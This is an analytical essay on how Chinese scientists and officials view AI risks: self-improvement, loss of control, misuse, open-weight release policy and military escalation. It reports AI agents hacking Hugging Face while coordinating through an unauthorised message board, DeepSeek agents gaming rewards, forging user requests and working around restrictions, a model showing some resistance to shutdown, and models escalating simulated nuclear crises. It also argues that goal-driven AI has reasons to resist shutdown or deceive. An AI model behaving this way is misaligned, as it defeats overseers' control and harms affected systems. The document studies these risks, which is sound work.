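Some of her examples are stronger than others. MiniMax's figure shows that AI types most of the code, but engineers may still decide what to build and whether it works. The Shanghai system is closer to self-improvement because it searches for better designs for AI itself, although a new design isn't necessarily a better one. DeepSeek is another example. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the computer system on which the company trains AI agents. Training them takes far more practice environments than people could build by hand, so DeepSeek has agents build them. Its researchers set rules for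 the agents and run a platform that checks the results. This is the second step in the list above, and its appearance in an engineering report that doesn't discuss recursive self-improvement supports Qian's argument.

Chinese safety researchers, by contrast, do identify loss of control as a risk. The risk framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published in July 2025 lists uncontrolled AI research by AI systems as a risk, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers agents that go wrong as they expand their own memories and tools. A foreign analyst who reads only company announcements would miss how much thought Chinese researchers have given to this.

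Many Chinese scientists also expect self-improvement to need a body. In the loop that Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, describes, a model perceives the world, predicts what will happen, acts through "hands and feet" and learns from the result. Qian finds versions of this idea among most of the seven scientists:

- Zhang Bo and Zhou see robots that learn from the physical world as the final stage on the way to AGI.
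- Zhang Ya-Qin adds a biological stage after that.
- Zheng thinks an AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them.
- Yao thinks robots are crucial for AI to understand the physical world, but that large models will remain the foundation.

If they are right, there will be more time to react, because a robot cannot learn to stack boxes much faster than it can move them. But if software alone is enough, a Chinese company that automates its programming could reach the dangerous stage while the country's leading scientists are focused on robots. Qian suspects that the robot theory is attractive in China because advanced chips are scarce there and the theory gives computing power a smaller role. She thinks American laboratories, which have plenty of chips, are biased in the other direction.

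Some developers say people are still firmly in charge. According to New Atlas, Xu Weixian, a researcher on the Chinese self-learning system ASI-Evolve, told the technology site 36Kr that his team rejects "blind evolution" without human guidance. He said people always propose the purpose and core ideas, and AI explores in that direction. Human guidance of this kind is a real safeguard, but developers will be tempted to drop it once AI's ideas are better than theirs.

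### Machines with goals of their own

Zeng's main argument is that AI could treat people badly without hating them. In 2023 he said that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should treat people kindly if they cannot treat other forms of life kindly. According to Wasil and Durgin, he concluded that the main obstacle to living alongside AI lies with humans.

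At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, Zeng put more weight on control. "We must never forget our responsibility, which is to control AI," he said. He added that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. The news site Guancha used that remark as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), and introduced him as a professor at Renmin University and director of his Beijing safety institute.

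Zeng's two remarks suggest different remedies. One is for people to behave better, which might help if AI learns from how they behave, and today's models do learn largely from human writing. But a system can learn what kindness is without adopting it as a goal. The other remedy is control, which doesn't depend on the machine's good will but becomes harder to maintain as the machine becomes more capable.

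Other Chinese scientists have described the danger in terms of consciousness or a will to live. Fang Binxing wrote in 2020 that AI might come to defend its "right to survive" and harm people to protect itself. Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram thinks Zhang probably means a combination of long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan.

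On that interpretation, the argument holds whether or not machines can have feelings. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It may also have reasons to deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. A developer who waited for signs of consciousness could therefore overlook a system that plans well enough to be dangerous without being conscious.

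Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told delegates to China's top political advisory body that AGI needs its own value system, a "heart" that matches human values, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024). Tang Jie, chief scientist of the company now called Z.ai, said he was working on "superalignment", which aims to keep even very capable AI in line with human values. The company had published no research on it by May 2024.

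In July 2025, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, joined foreign scientists in signing the "Shanghai Consensus". The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements from the same series of meetings had mostly described the danger as a future one.

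### When, and what would prevent it?

None of these warnings includes a probability, and few include a date. The table shows what each of the seven has said about timing and prevention.

| Scientist | How near | What he thinks would help |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Possible catastrophe "within our lifetimes" (joint statement, 2024) | Knowing AI's theoretical limits; filtering its errors |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed the same statement | A minimum share of company resources for safety |
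| Zeng Yi | A risk that has always existed | Human control; emergency powers to halt experiments |
| Huang Tiejun | Human-level AI around 2045 | Faster work on defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Sets levels of capability instead of dates | Safety that improves as fast as capability |
| Zhang Bo | A weak form is already here | Thorough testing and supervision from research to use |
| Zheng Nanning | When AI runs its own training | Keeping AI explainable and under human oversight |

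Huang comes closest to making a forecast. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can do, orders of magnitude faster. His preferred remedy, or at least his emphasis, has changed. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. This is reasonable advice for defending against an enemy's AI, but when people lose control of AI, the danger comes from their own system, and a more capable one may be harder to defend against. Logogram points out that BAAI, Huang's organisation, has not produced much safety research.

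Zhou has a more detailed plan, the "AI-45° Law", which plots capability on one axis of a graph and safety on the other. If the two improve equally, the line rises at 45 degrees, but Zhou thinks safety is currently behind. The law is a clear argument for spending more on safety, but nobody has a common unit for the two axes, so it is unclear how much safety should go with a given improvement in programming.

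Zhou's laboratory has tried to fill in the details with a ladder of techniques. At the bottom, developers train a model to behave roughly as people want. Higher up, they build ways to monitor and correct it, and at the top the model examines its own actions and improves its understanding of human values. In July 2025 Zhou added a five-level scale of AGI. At level four, AI would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, and he thinks it would need to be able to reflect on itself and evolve to be safe. The plan is weakest here, because it relies on the model's judgement when people are least able to check it. Logogram adds that several techniques on the ladder are still research goals, and that SafeWork-R1, a model the laboratory presents as safe by design, seems to have had fairly standard training.

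In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether people would have been better off never discovering uranium. Since people can't undo the discovery of AI, he wants companies to reserve a minimum share of their resources for safety. He and two other prominent Chinese technologists have suggested figures between 10 and 20 per cent. However, a company could meet such a quota by counting staff who remove banned content as safety staff.

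On 18 July 2026, Yao predicted that AI in five years would be completely different from today's (Wang, 2026, *知名院士，发出警醒*, "A famous academician sounds a warning"). In a speech the next day, he argued that some mathematical limits will remain (Hu, 2026, *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*). He said that however much data AI has, it is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which asks for a method that can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop. Yao also said that AI cannot break certain kinds of encryption, and that understanding such limits is essential to keeping AI safe and controllable.

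These limits offer less protection than they seem to. Some of the encryption is secure only if certain calculations are as hard as mathematicians assume. The halting problem also restricts people trying to control AI, because it means no test can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. And AI doesn't need to solve the halting problem to outwit people, who can't solve it either. Yao's practical advice was to treat AI as a partner that makes mistakes and to build ways to catch its mistakes.

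### CAICT's ranking: very severe, but not soon

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control "medium-low priority" in a November 2025 safety report. It considers the possible harm very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to Concordia AI. The report ranks risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Risks that are both severe and visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do limited harm.

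Gao Wen seems to hold a similar view. In late 2023 he wrote in two newspapers for Party readers that AGI could lead to human extinction, though he expects it to be a long way off.

Low probability alone doesn't justify low priority. If, to use invented numbers, a data leak is 90 per cent likely and would do 100 units of harm, while loss of control is 1 per cent likely within five years and would do a million, multiplying probability by harm gives 90 for the leak and 10,000 for loss of control. AGI's immaturity is the main reason that loss of control is unlikely soon, so counting the maturity of the technology as a separate factor lowers the risk's rank twice for the same reason.

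CAICT could reply that priorities should depend on what people can usefully do now. Nobody knows how a future AGI will work, so money spent on defences today might go to the wrong ones, while fixing data leaks helps people immediately. This is a good argument for waiting if people will get a clear warning well before the harm, can prepare in the time that remains, and can recover from a mistake.

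Loss of control does badly on all three conditions. Recursive self-improvement could leave less warning, and by definition people who have lost control cannot easily correct their mistake. Preparation is also slow. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend development of AI that threatens human survival. That would need a law, and China still has no general AI law three years after the State Council announced plans for one.

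So CAICT's ranking makes sense for expensive defences against a particular kind of future machine, but much less for laws, emergency plans and research that take years. CAICT seems to partly agree, since in February 2026 it added loss of control to the risks it tests for. ChinAI reports that CAICT's 2026 programme also includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code. This could give early warning of self-improvement if someone decides beforehand what result would call for action.

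### Company researchers after the incidents of 2026

According to an independent investigation by METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI, agents made by OpenAI carried out a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July 2026. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The incident gave Chinese experts a real case to discuss as well as laboratory experiments.

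Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, responded in September by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face this type of risk. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). He also called for balancing AI development with managing its risks.

Even if Xu is right, Chinese agents may soon be capable of a similar hack. Officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). If the same delay applies to hacking, Chinese agents would reach that capability between October 2026 and January 2027.

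DeepSeek's engineers have already encountered milder forms of the problem. Their September paper on their training system lists "Agent execution is untrustworthy" among the facts that the system must handle. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the last of well over a hundred authors, so his name on the paper doesn't show that he wrote the phrase, though foreign commentators have treated it as a warning from him. In context, the phrase is close to the ordinary engineering idea of untrusted software, which a careful operator keeps away from anything it could damage.

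DeepSeek's Huang and colleagues train their agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. Some agents looked for leftover answers in places they were not supposed to use, or tried to forge requests from the user. After the engineers added restrictions, one agent tried to get around them and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Other failures came from ordinary mistakes, with no sign of an attempt to cheat. The engineers now limit which files agents can open and which websites they can reach, but write that these controls "address only part of the problem".

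These agents pursued the reward, and the restrictions were in the way. They didn't need a wish to escape. This is a small, real example of the gap between what people want and what a machine learns to pursue. It is better evidence than a speech, because the engineers had to solve the problem to keep their system running. It doesn't show that more capable agents would resist people in general, and the engineers don't claim it does.

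Reuters found no evidence that agents using Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents might simply go unreported. This is hard to rule out, because Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones and their employees have not come forward with similar warnings.

The incidents changed what people in China were willing to discuss. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, said that models escaping their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". A month later the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran an article on whether AI development should slow down, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026). DeepSeek paid Concordia to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, and Concordia published the results in November.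 According to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026), Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, and showed some resistance to shutdown. By 4 December DeepSeek had also issued a risk-management policy, with stricter review before it releases its strongest models for anyone to download. The source for this is a headline linked from Lu's *微软总裁称AI正在失控，呼吁以更大胆措施防范技术失控* (2026), an article about Microsoft on the Chinese business site Yicai.

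## What do they say about misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities?

Chinese experts who write about misuse mostly rank cyberattacks first, because people already use AI to carry them out. Biological weapons come next, because they are less likely for now but could kill far more people. Xiao Qian of CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, gave a similar order in March 2026 in a collection of Chinese essays, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-state actors' misuse of AI and its impact on international security"). She calls cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation near-term risks, and considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons an unlikely danger with extremely severe consequences.

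Xiao presents this ranking as an international consensus, and her evidence comes from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, a test by OpenAI and a study by the American think tank RAND. Chinese and Western experts may therefore agree partly because they read the same studies. Xiao cautions that Bengio's report mostly describes how groups could misuse AI and gives few details of cases in which they have.

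### Cyberattacks by people with few skills

In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a joint statement with Bengio and other scientists in London, at the latest meeting in the series that produced the Shanghai Consensus. Tsinghua AIR, the research institute Zhang founded, published the text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged.

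In a serious cyberattack, the attacker looks for a flaw in the target's software, writes a program that exploits it, breaks in and then finds a way to the systems that matter. This used to take specialists weeks, but according to the signatories, some AI systems now do it in hours and have found flaws in every major operating system and browser. More people can therefore carry out attacks, and someone who once had time for a single target can try many.

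The hack of Hugging Face three months later supports part of the prediction, since OpenAI's agents kept up an intrusion for days. But these were test models at one of the world's best-equipped AI companies, so the incident doesn't show that a criminal with little money or training could do the same.

Webster, a Stanford researcher, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the model is only one part of a threat. Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found old flaws in important software, but a skilled security team with a great deal of computing power had been using it. Webster asks whether any attackers have the skill, computers and motive to harm China and lack only a better model. The London signatories expect AI to replace much of the skill. Researchers could help settle this by giving people without security training a frontier model and counting how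 many complete a whole attack on a test network.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, explains in the CISS collection why one might fear small groups more than states, even though states can already do everything that worries the signatories. Governments hold back partly because they fear retaliation and care about their reputation. A group that nobody can identify has little reason to worry about either, and the damage falls on its victims. It can also operate from a country with weak law enforcement. If Lu is right, threats of punishment will not deter such groups well, so it matters more whether they can get the capability at all.

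### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

In June 2026, in one of the English essays by her and her colleagues, Xiao warned that small groups or even individuals could gain biological "capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories". Her March essay explains how this could happen without AI inventing a weapon or seeing any secret data. Much of the relevant knowledge is public but scattered, and a person normally needs years of training to put it together. A model can collect it, explain it and answer increasingly detailed questions.

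Xiao cites two tests. In the first, OpenAI and outside academics tested whether GPT-4 could help non-specialists with chemistry. Without safeguards, the model helped them understand complicated processes faster than they could by ordinary searching, though it couldn't carry out or check any real synthesis. In the second, RAND researchers questioned three models from 2024 and got fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Two of the three were closed models, whose developers kept the weights private, so keeping a model closed did not prevent the problem.

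Both tests measured knowledge, and someone who understands every step on paper may still fail in the laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies. The London statement, which has newer evidence, says that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. It adds that in two years frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at writing experimental procedures and solving laboratory problems. Helping with some steps is far short of making a weapon, but the models have improved quickly.

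The signatories' figures for the possible harm are rhetorical. They write in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

Chinese experts offer less evidence on nuclear weapons. All of Xiao's CBRN examples are chemical or biological. Lu writes that AI could help groups develop and move nuclear weapons cheaply and secretly. He also suggests that a group might plant a hidden flaw in the AI of a state's nuclear command system and use it for blackmail. He gives no example of either. An AI model also cannot supply the nuclear material that a bomb needs. According to Concordia AI, a World Internet Conference report co-led by Zeng Yi lists missiles among the technologies that people might misuse AI to develop.

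### What terrorists have done with AI so far

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, looked for real cases of misuse and found mostly propaganda. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State Khorasan Province circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. In 2023, Islamic State's media arm had published a guide to using generative AI safely. Sun also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of talking to a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend, which encouraged his violent fantasies.

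Sun concludes that language models give terrorists something like a state's ability to spread propaganda, mobilise people and fight. His cases support the claim about propaganda but offer little evidence about fighting, since none involves a weapon that a group could not have made before. He also admits that terrorist groups' use of the technology is still scattered and experimental. He argues more convincingly that a group can produce extremist material in many languages for almost nothing, while governments need expensive systems to find it and trace its source.

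### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix faults quickly. Once it publishes the weights, thousands of people may hold copies. The company can release a safer version, but it can't see how people use the old one or make them delete it.

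People can also remove the safeguards from their copies. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developers trained it to, and that training is stored in its weights along with everything else it learned. Someone who has the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, at a small fraction of the original training cost. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, concludes that neither existing safeguards nor existing regulation can contain the risks this creates. The London signatories call current safeguards, particularly those on open-weight models, "fragile and routinely bypassed".

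These facts matter more in China than elsewhere because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* published Gabriel Wagner's essay "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Open weights were also a main subject of Concordia's July 2026 safety forum in Shanghai, where Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen spoke alongside Bengio.

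### The case for openness

Many Chinese scholars and officials describe AI as a global public good. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, told the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026 that AI should stop being something that one country or company keeps to itself. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued in July that AI should be a shared resource and called open-sourcing code an important way to achieve this. His article, published in a state-run magazine, explained a speech by Xi Jinping, so it is close to the official position. He also mentioned data security and cyber risks.

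Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Published weights meet both conditions, so they help a poor university as much as a rich one, but they also help terrorists. In 2024, Xue and his co-authors instead called AI safety a global public good, because everyone benefits if a dangerous capability does not spread.

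Defenders of computer systems have a more practical reason to want open weights. Cheng (2026), in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from Z.ai, helped to analyse and contain an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, quotes the defenders as saying they did in hours what would usually take days. They ran the model on their own computers, so they didn't have to send sensitive data to another company.

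This is good evidence that open models help defenders, but one success can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to fix a flaw on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that is still unfixed. Hospitals and small companies are often slow to install fixes. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, points out that open models can help here too, because they let more organisations check old software that gets little attention.

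Poorer countries would gain access to technology they could not build themselves. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that use of Chinese open models has spread quickly in Africa and Latin America. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, on a less generous motive. He expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Lu adds that governments may worry that helping poorer countries build up their AI will also help groups there that misuse it.

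Independence from American firms is probably the hardest motive for the government to give up. A user of a foreign closed model sends data abroad, can't inspect the model and may lose access at any moment. A Chinese closed model keeps the data at home, but its owner can still cut off the service. Only someone who has the weights can run the model offline for as long as they like, which matters to banks, ministries and the armed forces. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

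China's shortage of computing power strengthens this motive. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had only five per cent of America's computing power. If a company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere improve the model on their own computers, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Publishing weights also wins customers who distrust Chinese companies. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said of the American market that "people just don't accept your API", meaning that they won't use a model available only through the company's own service.

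### The case for limits

Xiao lists three objections to open weights. People can remove a model's protections and use it for harm. The developer can't see what later users do, so investigators struggle to work out who is responsible. And models spread faster than governments can write rules for them.

Open models can also spread flaws. Developers who build on one usually start from its weights, so a weakness or hidden instruction in the original can pass to the new model. Cheung and Wang report that Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. If researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used Qwen model, Alibaba could correct its own version, but the developers of the derived models would each have to fix theirs, and many may no longer maintain them. Openness also helps outsiders find such flaws, so this risk is a stronger reason to test models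 carefully before release than to keep them closed.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States has the computers but already has stronger models. Webster agrees that the best open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

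Hardware is a barrier to a lone attacker, but less of one to a criminal group that can rent computers. Sun expects non-state actors to do this, and wants cloud companies to check who their customers are. The engineer's argument also weakens part of the case for openness, because if hardly anyone can run the largest models, few people in poor countries can. They can use the models cheaply through a hosting company, but so can an attacker, and some hosts will check their customers less carefully than others.

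Sun's proposals go further than might be expected from a scholar at a Chinese think tank. He wants international export controls to cover highly capable models, and he borrows ideas from American rules. He thinks those rules mainly serve the US aim of winning the technology race, but accepts that they also make it harder for unidentified users to obtain powerful models. He also wants governments to hold developers responsible for open models after release. Developers can meet that responsibility by publishing warnings and corrections, but they can't control the copies other people hold.

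Xiao thinks the problem is the fast, uncontrolled spread of particular capabilities, and wants developers to ask which ones they can safely publish. She doesn't think closing models would solve it, because closed models concentrate power in a few large companies and people misuse them too.

### Can China wait for the Americans to find the dangers?

Several Chinese experts told Webster that American laboratories would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, so Beijing could watch what goes wrong in the United States and stop the next Chinese release if necessary. Webster thinks this may be one reason the government has not restricted open weights. The government also has economic reasons to hold off on restrictions, and it may judge that safeguards such as filtering training data are enough.

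The plan works best for dangers that appear inside a laboratory, such as a model that deceives its developers. American companies would probably discover these first, and some would disclose them publicly. The plan works less well for misuse, because the leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems. If a Chinese company later publishes the weights of an equally capable model, it will be the first to make that capability available to everyone, and the American experience will provide little evidence of what happens next.

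Six months is also a short time to agree on rules. If a danger becomes clear only after people find new ways to use an existing model, the Chinese version may already be public. The waiting plan can't undo that release, though it can prevent the next one.

### Proposals for tiered release

Many Chinese scholars who want limits favour tiered rules that depend on what a model can do. Legal scholars such as Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan have for years argued for some form of tiered regulation. The table compares two newer Chinese proposals, which Cheung and Wang describe, with Xiao's ideas and those of the London signatories.

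| Proposal | What developers could publish | What would face limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing, Nankai University | Basic and general-purpose technology, after filing with a regulator | Security assessments and export controls for frontier technology; technology central to national security would normally stay closed |
| Huang Li | Anything that is not on a negative list | No published weights for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems |
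| Xiao Qian | General reasoning and programming help | Restricted release for models with proven CBRN-related abilities or advanced skill at deception |
| London signatories | Models below agreed thresholds for cyber capability | Testing and delay above the thresholds; high-risk biological abilities only for verified users |

Huang's rule is the simplest and most restrictive. Any good programming model can find flaws in software, so read literally, the rule would probably stop Chinese companies from publishing any frontier model. Xiao's version leaves programming help open, but programming and hacking use many of the same skills, so someone would have to decide what counts as hacking.

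Chen's tiers serve a different purpose from Xiao's. Export controls and national security reviews can stop valuable Chinese technology from leaving the country, while Xiao wants to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. The two aims often require restricting different models. For example, a harmless model that uses an innovative training method might be restricted only under Chen's tiers, and a second-rate model that is good at designing pathogens only under Xiao's.

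The government's motives are just as mixed. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials at the meetings also talked about punishing the theft and leakage of AI technology. A contributor to DigiChina found it unclear whether worries about safety or about losing know-how prompted the talk of restrictions. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already described growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change.

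The London signatories want a legal agreement between governments and developers because they don't think voluntary promises are enough. For cyber capabilities, their main remedy is to delay general access to a powerful model so that trusted defenders can first use it to find and repair flaws. Delay matters most for open weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone and waiting unnecessarily only postpones access by a few months.

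Delay helps less with biology, because programmers can repair a flaw in a browser in days but nobody can prepare a country for a new pathogen that quickly. For open models, the signatories therefore recommend removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which makes a model harder to misuse than teaching it to refuse does. Someone with the right data could still teach the model that knowledge later, and the signatories describe filtering as a way to slow the spread while researchers develop stronger safeguards. They also want companies that make DNA to check every order, which would help whether the customer had used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

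### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some Chinese companies have begun to limit what they release without waiting for a law. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. GLM-5.3 is the successor to the model that Hugging Face's defenders used. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group first, which leaves time to find problems before everyone else gets it. If the last stage includes publishing the weights, that stage still can't be reversed.

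Companies also keep models closed for reasons unrelated to safety. ByteDance doesn't publish the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Webster thinks it probably did so to earn money from its cloud service. Alibaba then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had limited the model's hacking ability for safety reasons. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from the practice tasks it learned from by trial and error, while preserving its general programming skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these changes.

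The treated model therefore failed 19 per cent of the time, up from 9.5, but it still succeeded on four tasks out of five and did better than the previous Kimi model. Much of a model's hacking ability evidently comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it. An attacker could also train the open model on cybersecurity material, much of which is public.

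Moonshot made its announcement about a week after China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws. The company must have decided on its training data before then, so it wasn't simply reacting to the published draft, though it may have known what was coming. It also had another reason to act, because American and British government testers had found that the safeguards on its previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks.

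Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to the best models anywhere, so it rises whenever they improve. Moonshot could release the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos once another company had a better one, even if only trusted defenders could use that better model.

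## What do civilian scholars say about AI and military escalation?

Chinese scholars of international relations think AI makes a war that neither China nor the United States wants more likely. Their main text is the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, which draws on the Tsinghua security centre's unofficial talks with Brookings.

The argument goes back to the first rounds of those talks, led by Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings. Each wrote an essay afterwards. In Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu doubted that countries would agree to ban AI weapons and called the militarisation of AI "all but inevitable". She named three problems. AI weapons might cause more damage than their users intended. An enemy might corrupt the data that a system learns from, so that commanders act on false intelligence. And machines lack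 common sense and can't explain their conclusions, which makes them hard to work with in a crisis. The Chinese participants proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to make it clearer where a person must be in charge.

### From a single drone to a nuclear crisis

Fu wrote mostly about weapons. Qi, an international security scholar at Peking University, considers all military uses of AI and groups the risks by the level at which it is used.

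The tactical level covers individual weapons and units. AI helps a drone recognise a target, or shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Qi thinks the risks are smallest here because each system has a limited job, but he warns that a local mistake can spread. If an American drone fired on a Chinese one over the South China Sea, nobody would die, but both governments would have to decide how to respond.

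At the operational level, AI combines information from satellites, radar and several branches of the armed forces, and advises commanders on a whole theatre of war. Qi's main worry here is speed, because once one side can decide and strike within minutes, the other is under pressure to act just as quickly. Without good communication, he argues, a battle at this pace could move too fast for human commanders to follow, or could "seduce" them into escalating, and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

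Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That leaves an officer time to do little more than accept or reject the machine's answer, whereas 20 minutes is enough to telephone a superior or check a second sensor.

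Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten of them to confirm the warning. If AI does the analysis in one minute, leaders gain nine minutes to think, because the missile's flight time is fixed. In a battle, though, the enemy sets the deadline, and both sides are likely to use the time they save to strike sooner. Qi's argument about speed is therefore stronger for theatre warfare than for nuclear early warning.

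### Why commanders might trust a wrong answer

Speed matters more if the advice is bad, and Ding and Jiang give several reasons to expect bad advice from AI in a nuclear crisis. There is very little data on nuclear crises to train it on. Some missiles and bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so AI may misread an ordinary attack as an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons. An enemy can feed it fake radar signals. And if American developers assume that China is hostile, their systems may be more likely to recommend attacking.

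Ding and Jiang expect people to trust machines too much, which would make officers less likely to catch such errors. Users often stop checking a system that is usually right, or assume that a new system has the same safety checks as the one it replaced. The article's best evidence comes from Gaza, where the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants. Its operators said they contributed almost nothing beyond approving its choices.

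This shows that a person can be formally in charge but have little influence on the decision. It's weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because an officer approving one of many air strikes is under different pressures from a president deciding whether to start a nuclear war. A president is likely to ask more questions if there is time.

AI models might also give aggressive advice even when their data hasn't been corrupted. The Irregular Warfare Center describes an experiment in which three models handled simulated nuclear crises. All three escalated, and none ever backed down under acute pressure. The simulations had no real consequences, though, and an armed force would probably train a general-purpose chatbot further before using it in a crisis.

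### When nuclear forces become easier to find

At the strategic level, Qi worries most about second-strike capability, a country's ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. This ability depends on hiding some weapons, for example on trucks or submarines, so that no enemy can destroy them all at once. AI could make these hidden weapons easier to find by searching satellite images and sensor data much faster than people can.

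Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 mobile missiles. Its stronger rival can find and destroy 60 in a surprise attack, and the rival's missile defences can stop half of the remaining 40, so 20 get through. That would deter any sane leader from attacking. If AI lets the rival destroy 95 and stop four-fifths of the remaining five, only one gets through. The stronger side may then be tempted to strike, or at least to take more risks in a crisis. The weaker side faces what Qi calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma, because if it fires all 100 first, 20 get through the improved defences instead of one.

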